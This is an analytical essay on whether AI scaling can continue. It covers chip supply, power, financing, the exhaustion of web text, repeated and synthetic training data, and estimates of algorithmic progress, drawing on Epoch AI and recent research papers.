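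Epoch calculates that once their share stops rising, the labs can keep growing fourfold a year only if the world more than doubles its capital spending on AI every year, even with chips getting cheaper. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to make the whole economy grow much faster.

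Each lab also divides its compute between training and other uses. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving its users. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that the final training runs for released models take less than half of R&D compute, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If that held for OpenAI in 2025, its final runs took under a quarter of its compute, and it could in principle have made them at least four times larger without buying more chips, but only by giving up its experiments and its paying customers. In practice, the R&D share fell from 2024 to 2025, so serving customers has been taking compute away from training.

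### Making the chips

TSMC's most advanced capacity used to go mostly into mobile phones. AI now takes about half of it, so AI's share can only double once more. If new AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and chips improve 30% a year, AI needs about 1.9 times as many chips each year. If TSMC also expands its advanced capacity by 20% a year, AI's share has to grow 1.6-fold a year and would reach 100% in about a year and a half, or by spring 2028.

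That estimate assumes that the processors themselves are the scarce part, but they weren't in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks that year were high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside the processor) and advanced packaging (the step that joins the two). Memory also makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These bottlenecks could cause chip output to fall behind before AI has taken over TSMC's advanced factories. If suppliers clear them, the factories could become the next bottleneck.

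The hardest machines to get for a new chip factory are for lithography, which prints the circuit patterns onto silicon, and for the most advanced chips only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Todd suggests that even with ASML working flat out, world chip production might grow only about 20% a year from 2029. He bases this on remarks by the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel and on a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, then

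1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56

and compute grows by a little over half each year. A tenfold increase would take more than five years. At the 4.2-fold rate of past training runs it took about 19 months.

The 30% is less secure than the 20% over the long run, because chip design has had its own one-time gains. The 20% is a guess about ASML's maximum growth in output, but even if ASML managed 40%, compute would grow 1.82-fold a year and a tenfold increase would still take almost four years.

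A war over Taiwan would stop the supply of new chips much more abruptly. Todd cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who in February 2025 put the chance of a Chinese invasion before 2030 at 25%. He expects that an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and that resuming production elsewhere would take a couple of years. Labs could keep working with the chips they already had.

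### Why each tenfold increase takes longer

Big projects take longer than small ones, even with no shortage of parts. Epoch AI made this argument in 2025 with rough estimates of lead time, the time from planning a project to using its result.

| A lab's total compute investment | What it has to do | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
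| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre and a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Get a chip factory upgraded | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Get a new advanced chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds very roughly a year to the lead time. This slows growth because investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns and decide again than pay for a thousandfold increase at once and risk finding that the product doesn't sell. If the three steps have lead times of one, two and three years, the thousandfold increase takes six years, compared with three if each step took a year. In 2025 OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch's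 adjustment for lead times moved the date to about 2035.

Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that growth in training compute slowed once before, when runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and began to need large dedicated clusters.

The prediction that growth would soon slow has not held up well so far. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, so its spending growth sped up. Builders have also beaten the usual lead times. xAI finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, while projects of that size typically took one to two years. In 2025 Epoch expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but in 2026 it projected that Hyperion would become the world's largest AI data centre by January 2028.

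An expected pause in the growth of the largest computing sites fits the argument better. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expects two or three very large sites to bring the record back to its trend. This gap could make the largest training runs come in bursts, unless labs link several sites together, which so far they have done only for smaller runs.

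Epoch acknowledged that lead times might grow only half as fast as it estimated, and that companies could apply for permits before they had the money. Its weakest assumption was probably that investors would wait to see returns before paying for the next step, which Anthropic's lenders did not do.

### Electricity

In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase (reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The projection assumes governments' stated policies and already allows for slow grid connections and for shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment, which the agency expects to last for years.

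Data centres now have about 120 GW of capacity, and the IEA expects another 120 GW before 2030, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. Three-quarters of the addition, or 90 GW, is for AI. OpenAI had 1.9 GW in 2025, and outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If the two labs then tripled their power every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, their combined total would grow from 11 GW to about 100 GW by the end of 2028, and the increase would use up almost all of the 90 GW. If their power grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate implied by OpenAI's plans for 2027, they would reach that level in 2029.

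So the IEA's projection and the labs' recent growth cannot both hold past about 2028. The projection is a scenario, and builders could exceed it, as they plan to. By August 2026 developers had plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants for US data centres, nearly the European Union's entire gas capacity, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. But turbines are scarce, and planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland already far exceed what local grids can support. The IEA says not all of them will be built.

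Todd's estimates for the United States point to the same few years. He estimates that if AI chip sales hold steady, the chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. A further tenfold increase by 2030 would require 40% or more. The international scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio also lists energy and data among the bottlenecks that could make progress slow or level off before 2030 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

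High electricity prices alone would not stop the labs. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over five years, construction costs $7.6 billion a year, so tripling the operating bill would raise the total yearly cost by only about a fifth. Labs can outbid almost any other user of electricity, but the wait for new supply is harder to shorten with money. A new renewable plant takes one to five years, and a transmission line can take several times as long.

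### Paying for it

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. You and Bye know of hardly any company that has grown so fast at this size. Anthropic's revenue looks somewhat too large relative to OpenAI's because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own cut.

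Revenue has therefore been growing faster than compute spending. By the end of July, Anthropic was earning $65 billion a year, and its compute spending that quarter was running at nearly $40 billion a year. This is a much healthier position than critics of the build-up usually describe, though a lab has other costs too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that labs often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. If they buy too much, their margins suffer, and if they buy too little, customers hit usage limits and leave.

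The gap is wider for the industry as a whole. Epoch expected capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, while all generative AI was earning nearly $200 billion. The money has come largely from the profits of the big technology companies, but their capital spending was on course to overtake the cash coming in from their businesses in the third quarter of 2026. Once spending takes all of that cash, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to spend more.

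Borrowing has gone well so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. The largest piece works as follows:

- Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up for the purpose, which uses the money to buy racks of Google's AI chips.
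- Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and its payments repay the investors.
- If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.
- The other $4.5 billion has no such protection, and those investors get their money back last. They receive 8.5% interest, against 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

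Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google covers part of the losses if the company renting those buildings stops paying. The lenders release the money for the chips in about sixteen stages as the racks arrive. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW of computing by 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW would cost about $760 billion.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the labs in the near term. The evidence for this is good at the scale of early 2026 but weaker at ten times that scale, because most lenders were relying on guarantees from Broadcom or Google as well as on Anthropic. Both guarantors make money from the AI build-up, so a slump bad enough to stop Anthropic's payments would probably hurt them too. The commitments are also growing quickly. The total in The Information's headline, *How Anthropic Clinched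 $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, is about eight times Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of July.

Companies that build data centres for others are more worried about money. Unlike Google, they have no large older business to pay for construction. An article in The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, ahead of compute, in introducing a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It puts the cost of data centres through 2030 at close to $7 trillion, using an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive of up to $50 billion per gigawatt.

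They were also the ones that suffered when AI shares fell in autumn 2026. Asianet Newsable reported that by mid-November a fund of specialist AI cloud companies had lost over 43% of its value since the start of the year, while a fund of more traditional data-centre companies had gained 9%. Lower share prices make raising money by selling shares more expensive and tend to make lenders more careful. Epoch's study of Anthropic's debt dates from August, before shares fell, and the latest compute spending figures end in September. It is too early to tell whether anyone will build less because of the drop in share prices.

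Unlike the physical limits, money could therefore become the limit at almost any time. A loss of confidence could halt construction in 2027 even if chips and power were available. If confidence holds, money becomes the limit when yearly spending reaches several trillion dollars, around the end of the decade.

### What larger revenues could loosen

The usual reply to these limits is that AI revenue could pay for overcoming them. Todd thinks revenue could reach trillions of dollars in one to three years on current trends. A further hundredfold increase in training compute, which would cost trillions, might then be affordable, much as railways were during the industrial revolution. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, so customers with trillions to spend could fund a far larger expansion. Labs could also pay two or three times the normal price for electricity.

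The revenue growth behind this reply cannot last long. If the two labs' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, according to a calculation by You and Bye, who don't offer it as a forecast. Either revenue growth slows within that time, or AI will have changed the economy so much that limits based on today's economy no longer apply.

Timing is a bigger problem for the reply. If the trillions arrive in 2028 and TSMC's customers order new factories that year, the factories open in 2032 or 2033. For extra factories to help in 2030, someone had to commit the money in 2025 or 2026, based on revenue that didn't exist yet. Anthropic's lenders did something like this on a small scale, but chipmakers have been harder to persuade. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, chipmakers and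 investors reacted with disbelief.

Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, and faster construction or better chip designs could help sooner. If spending levelled off, compute would still grow, because each year's chips would add to those already running. Most forecasts that Todd has compared, including OpenAI's, show compute growth slowing gradually after about 2028. High revenues would probably come too late to prevent this slow period, but they would strongly affect how long it lasts.

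## Is training data running out?

A lab that buys more chips also needs more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so text should grow with the square root of compute. Compute for training leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, training text should grow about 2.2-fold a year. The supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to figures used in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

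Text is the clearest example of a one-time gain. People took decades to write the web, and developers went from training on a small fraction of it to much of it within a few years. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3, just over a year later, on 15 trillion. Another tenfold increase would require 150 trillion tokens, more than the estimated 130 trillion in Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages used to build most open datasets.

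### How much text there is

Researchers usually cite an estimate from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; updated 2024). The paper multiplies the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes, and converts the total to tokens at roughly four bytes each. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, it estimates about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

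Epoch AI then counted only 10% to 40% of the text as usable, because much of the web is junk. It also multiplied the stock by three to five, because developers can train on good text more than once. The result is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Since this figure includes repetition, the amount of distinct usable text is perhaps 60 to 100 trillion tokens.

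Training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Allowing for some slowdown in compute growth, Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole stock of text in about 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, over a thousand times as much as GPT-4. The date comes about a year earlier if labs train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla rule implies, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run.

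Even a large error in the estimated stock would move the date only a little. At 2.4-fold annual growth, ten times as much text would last only an extra 2.6 years. For the same reason, new sources of human data would not delay the date much. Social media and messaging apps hold about two quadrillion tokens, but using them would add only about a year and a half and would badly violate users' privacy. The web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to about 1,350 trillion, which the team also thought too little to prevent a shortage. Ten million people typing all day, every day, could write 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

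The team originally predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. It pushed the date back after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which meant that far more text was usable. Papers from 2026 still rely on the updated figures, and compute has grown on schedule. If it grows fivefold each year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP between the summers of 2027 and 2028. Reinforcement learning now takes a large share of training compute, but if pretraining gets only half, the date is just five months later.

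### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much repeating training data helps. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, varying the amount of distinct text and the number of passes through it. Their largest model's loss was only 0.5% higher after four passes through 44 billion tokens than after one pass through 178 billion.

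They fitted a formula in which repeated text gradually loses its value:

effective data = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the amount of distinct text and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The 15 is a fitted constant.

| Passes through the text | Worth this many times as much fresh text |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

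So four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, and there is little to gain beyond about sixteen. The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because its predicted loss never rises. In the experiments, some models that went through the text 44 times got worse partway through training.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that the useful number of passes over the same text depends on the model. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text in all their main experiments. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes when the model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it had 300. With the amount of distinct text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. That is a bad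 sign for labs that keep building larger models without more web text to train them on. Chai and Xiong predict that, past a certain point, using more compute on the same text makes the model worse, whether the compute is used for more parameters or more passes.

### Aschenbrenner's bet

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls this problem the data wall. Removing duplicates from Common Crawl leaves about 30 trillion tokens, so he thought Llama 3 was already using most of the useful data. He expected progress to plateau despite all the investment unless the labs found a new approach, but he bet that they would.

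His main reason was that nobody had tried very hard. Pretraining has a model skim a dense maths textbook once, while a student reads a few pages, argues with friends and retries the exercises until the material makes sense. Labs could have models study more like the student, and they now had a reason to spend billions on it. He also pointed to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. It first learned to imitate human games and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. Industry insiders were confident too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling.

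Aschenbrenner thought a solution might even speed up progress, since models spend most of their training on junk. He admitted there was "a very real chance" of a stall, and he had little public evidence either way, because labs had stopped publishing this kind of research. The Go comparison also has a weakness, because most written work has no equivalent of the rules that determine who won a game of Go.

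### Getting more out of the same text

Villalobos and colleagues reviewed methods for selecting better training text and found modest gains, in one case about the same as having 20% more data.

Changing how models train on scarce text has helped more. Kim and colleagues asked what a lab should do with unlimited compute and only 200 million tokens. The usual recipe of larger models and more passes over the data eventually raised the loss, because the models were memorising the text. The researchers fixed this by raising weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual setting. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one very large model. With five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the method did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times the data. They estimated that this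 multiple would rise to 5.17 with unlimited models of unlimited size. In a separate test, they trained one small model on the output of eight averaged ones, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, started with strong weight decay and added a second training task, in which the model predicts text after random words have been blanked out. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. Like Chai and Xiong, they also found that the penalty for scarce text grows with model size.

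Another approach is to have a model rewrite the text. A rewrite adds no facts, but it makes memorising the exact wording less useful. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found, across more than 1,000 trained models, that replacing a third of the web text with rephrased text let models reach the same loss five to ten times faster on large datasets. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and textbooks a model wrote from scratch were clearly worse. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of simple rephrasing levelled off at the equivalent of about 1.5 times as much data. Combining the rewrites into longer documents raised this to 1.8 times.

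The best result for rewriting comes from Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They rewarded the rewriting model for staying faithful to the source and for covering what the model in training hadn't yet learned. Training on the rewrites was equivalent to having 3.4 to 5.2 times as much distinct text as plain repetition was. Their two larger models beat models trained on the same amount of fresh human text.

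These multipliers have different baselines, so multiplying them would be a mistake. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used thousands of times less text than Llama 3. If a fivefold gain held at full scale, it would support 25 times the compute, or two more years of growth at the current rate. Some of that gain would also be one-time, since a lab can correct its weight decay only once.

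### Models trained on models' output

Machine-written text is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, close to the amount of good text in Common Crawl. But training models on other models' output could cause model collapse, in which they get worse with each generation.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare material disappears first, because a fact that appears in one sentence in a million will probably be missing from a sample of 100,000 sentences, and the next model then can't learn it. Errors also build up, and later models wrote things the first would never have produced. When the team kept a random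 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when synthetic text joins the old text instead of replacing it. They used simple children's stories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written in the first place. With replacement, the loss rose from one generation to the next. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. They proved a similar result for a simplified linear model. With replacement, every round adds about the same error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the error added in round *i* shrinks as 1/*i*², and

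1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

so the total stays bounded however many rounds there are.

Error can still grow while staying bounded. The error of the team's image generator rose slowly even with accumulation, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes evidence that too much accumulated synthetic data gives a worse model than real data alone. Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of collapse. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to a catastrophic one. They concluded that the worst predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially that developers delete all their earlier data, but they took the loss of rare material seriously.

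Checking the synthetic text helps too. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), experiments have shown that checked synthetic data can work much better than unchecked data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset. But *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that a checker with a narrow standard of quality removes variety and brings on model collapse.

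Programs can reliably check solutions in mathematics and programming, so a developer can have a model attempt many problems, keep the solutions that pass, and train the next model on them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone. This source of data isn't fixed in size, because a stronger model can solve harder problems and so produce new material. It is language models' closest equivalent to AlphaGo's second stage, self-play, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems draws on the same source.

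### Work that is slow to judge

Villalobos and colleagues doubted that this success would carry over to fields where results are harder to check, which include much valuable work. The web is full of finished reports and programs, but it has few records of how people made them, such as abandoned drafts or notes from meetings where someone changed the plan.

Labs could pay for such records. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or roughly a million tokens per working month. At that rate, recording a trillion tokens would take about 80,000 person-years. At $100,000 per person-year, this would cost $8 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

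Money helps less with finding out which of the recorded decisions were good. A program can check a proof in seconds, but a company may need two years to learn whether a reorganisation worked, and by then the market will have changed too. Each project also gives only one result, while a model learning mathematics can try the same problem thousands of times. Labs can ask experts or other models to grade the work early, but this rewards work that looks good to the grader, the same problem that narrow checkers have.

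More of this data may come from AI systems doing real work and seeing what happens. Villalobos and colleagues suggested learning from users' messages and real-world experiments, and thought models would probably need something like this to surpass human knowledge of the world. Such data accumulates only as fast as the projects that produce it. If models need a lot of it, we could get something like Todd's long scenario, in which AI is excellent at well-defined tasks but unreliable at long, vague ones.

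### Has the wall stopped anyone?

Most languages have been short of training data for years. Muennighoff and colleagues noted in 2023 that most languages have several orders of magnitude less text than a large model would need. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists medicine, mathematics and high-quality code as short of data.

Among the leading models, the best candidate for one held back by a shortage of data was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025 after using less pretraining compute than for its predecessor. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, this seemed to confirm that scaling was dead. Many in the industry disagreed, partly because labs were still waiting for large enough data centres, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the trend of rising compute. If Todd is right that a much larger pretraining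 run explains the strength of Anthropic's Mythos, at least one lab has found enough data to keep scaling.

Outsiders can't tell how hard that was, because the leading labs rarely say how much text they use or how much of it a model wrote. Getting through 2026 also doesn't prove that the workarounds are good enough, since the updated forecast's central date for using up the human text is 2028. Aschenbrenner's bet has proved right in mathematics and programming, where checked solutions provide new training material. For general text, the labs may only now be starting to need the rewriting methods to work at full scale.

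## Will better algorithms keep coming?

A lab that cannot buy more chips or find more text can still look for better ways to train its models. Aschenbrenner credits algorithms with about half of the growth in effective compute, or half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. Algorithmic gains are much harder to measure than hardware growth, and recent experiments suggest that much of the gain depended on the hardware.

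A method that gets the same score with a third of the compute counts as a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* gives an example from translation, where the Transformer beat a three-year-old design with 61 times less training compute.

Comparing an old method with a new one is easy only when someone has trained both to the same level of performance. Today's best models do things that no older design did, so researchers have to estimate how the old design would have performed with far more compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, found that the estimated pace of progress could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target level was easy or hard. The old method could have reached an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem unimportant, but it might have needed an enormous amount to reach a hard one,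 so researchers attribute nearly all the progress to algorithms.

### Half the compute every eight months

The usual figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on predicting Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. They took the Chinchilla formula, left out the floor because their data couldn't pin it down, and let each parameter and each training token count for more as the years passed:

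loss = A/(N × e^(pt))^a + B/(D × e^(qt))^b

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and p and q are the yearly rates at which methods make better use of parameters and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the combined rate is p + q. This was about 0.99, and e^0.99 is about 2.7, so each year a given amount of compute could do what would have taken about 2.7 times as much the year before.

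Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% range is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of between 6.3 and 1.8 each year. From 2014 to 2023, that trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from better algorithms, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the rest to algorithms.

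Ho and his coauthors warned that their data didn't directly show a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. Their method also couldn't separate better algorithms from better training text. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies another problem: the formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. If the labs with the best methods also train the largest models, the formula attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if the best methods go with small budgets. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho called this problem potentially devastating because the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

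### Taking the improvements out again

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped its components one at a time for older ones, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function (a simple step inside each layer) reduced it 1.17-fold. The largest single gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers. Newer learning-rate schedules gave a gain of less than 5%.

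The gains didn't multiply. Multiplied together, the separate gains from four of the changes come to 3.55-fold, but undoing all four at once removed only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the modern engine would look more valuable than it is.

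They also compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A Transformer has direct access to all earlier tokens in its window. At this small scale, the whole change from LSTM to modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

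Scale turned out to be most of the explanation. The team trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew from 7.9-fold at an easier loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. The gap between modern and older Transformers barely widened. Switching from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's also matters more in larger runs, because the two recipes diverge as runs grow.

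Extrapolating the results to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a gain of 352-fold from the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold. The first two changes account for 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is stronger than the evidence for the total. The experiments were tiny, and the total depends on extending their trends across several orders of magnitude. When the team made the gap between the two trends 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier abstract by Gundlach and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gave a total of 6,930-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers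 but very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

### A gain that grows with compute

The team's fitted curves show how an improvement can look worthless in a small test. Multiplying compute by ten cuts the part of the loss above the floor by 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer, because the exponents are 0.067 and 0.093. Suppose a Transformer can match an LSTM that uses compute C while using only C/g. Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain, g, grows in proportion to

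C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

so each thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about seven. The table compares this with an imaginary trick that always doubles efficiency.

| Compute used by the LSTM | Gain from the Transformer | Gain from the fixed trick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 FLOP | 1-fold (none) | 2-fold |
| 10^16 FLOP | 7-fold | 2-fold |
| 10^19 FLOP | 49-fold | 2-fold |
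| 10^22 FLOP | 340-fold | 2-fold |

Only the second row is close to the scale of the team's experiments, and the other rows are extrapolated from the curves. A researcher with only 10^13 FLOP would keep the trick and discard the Transformer.

If nobody invented anything after the Transformer and labs only trained larger ones, efficiency measured against the LSTM would still rise every year, even though the algorithm hadn't changed. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but would show a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

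The paper may even understate how much of the gain from better algorithms depends on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size conflict: 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

### Same model, same text

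The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids the problem of scale by holding it fixed. Volunteers compete to be the fastest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss on a set body of text, using the same eight chips. They may change the model's design and how they train it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the record fell in 82 steps from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

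Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates from these records that the compute needed falls about 1.6-fold a year. This is close to the 1.58-fold a year that the earlier experiments imply for runs of about 10^18 FLOP. The match is less impressive than it looks because the earlier figure includes the switch to the Transformer, which happened before the contest began.

The 1.6 figure also depends on the starting date. Gundlach spreads the contest's roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2, because the first entry was very similar to GPT-2. The gain would be more than fivefold a year if spread over the two years in which contestants made it. The longer period seems fairer, since contestants could use ideas that others had published since 2019, and some of their tricks work only on a model of this size. Still, the contest shows how quickly a small group can improve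 a recipe when each test takes minutes.

### Catching up with earlier models

The highest estimates instead measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls once some model has reached it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each score on an index of ten benchmarks, from 2023 to 2025. The median rate of improvement was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

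The estimates behind those figures range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score chosen, and some of the trend lines rest on only two or three models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that models such as Grok 3, which used a lot of compute inefficiently, had made later models look good by comparison. Removing the two models the critic named left the median at 16 and reduced the average to 44. The critic accepted that the true rate was well above threefold a year, but still thought the method exaggerated it. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

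Catching up is faster because followers can learn from the leader. In distillation, developers train a small model on a large model's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the large model's performance with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the large model. Distillation can quickly reduce the compute needed for an existing ability, but it cannot produce the first model with that ability. Newer models also tend to reason for longer, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

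*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found the same contrast in 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a general-knowledge benchmark fell 50-fold. Methods that spread across the field accounted for a 7.5-fold reduction. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance, and the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold.

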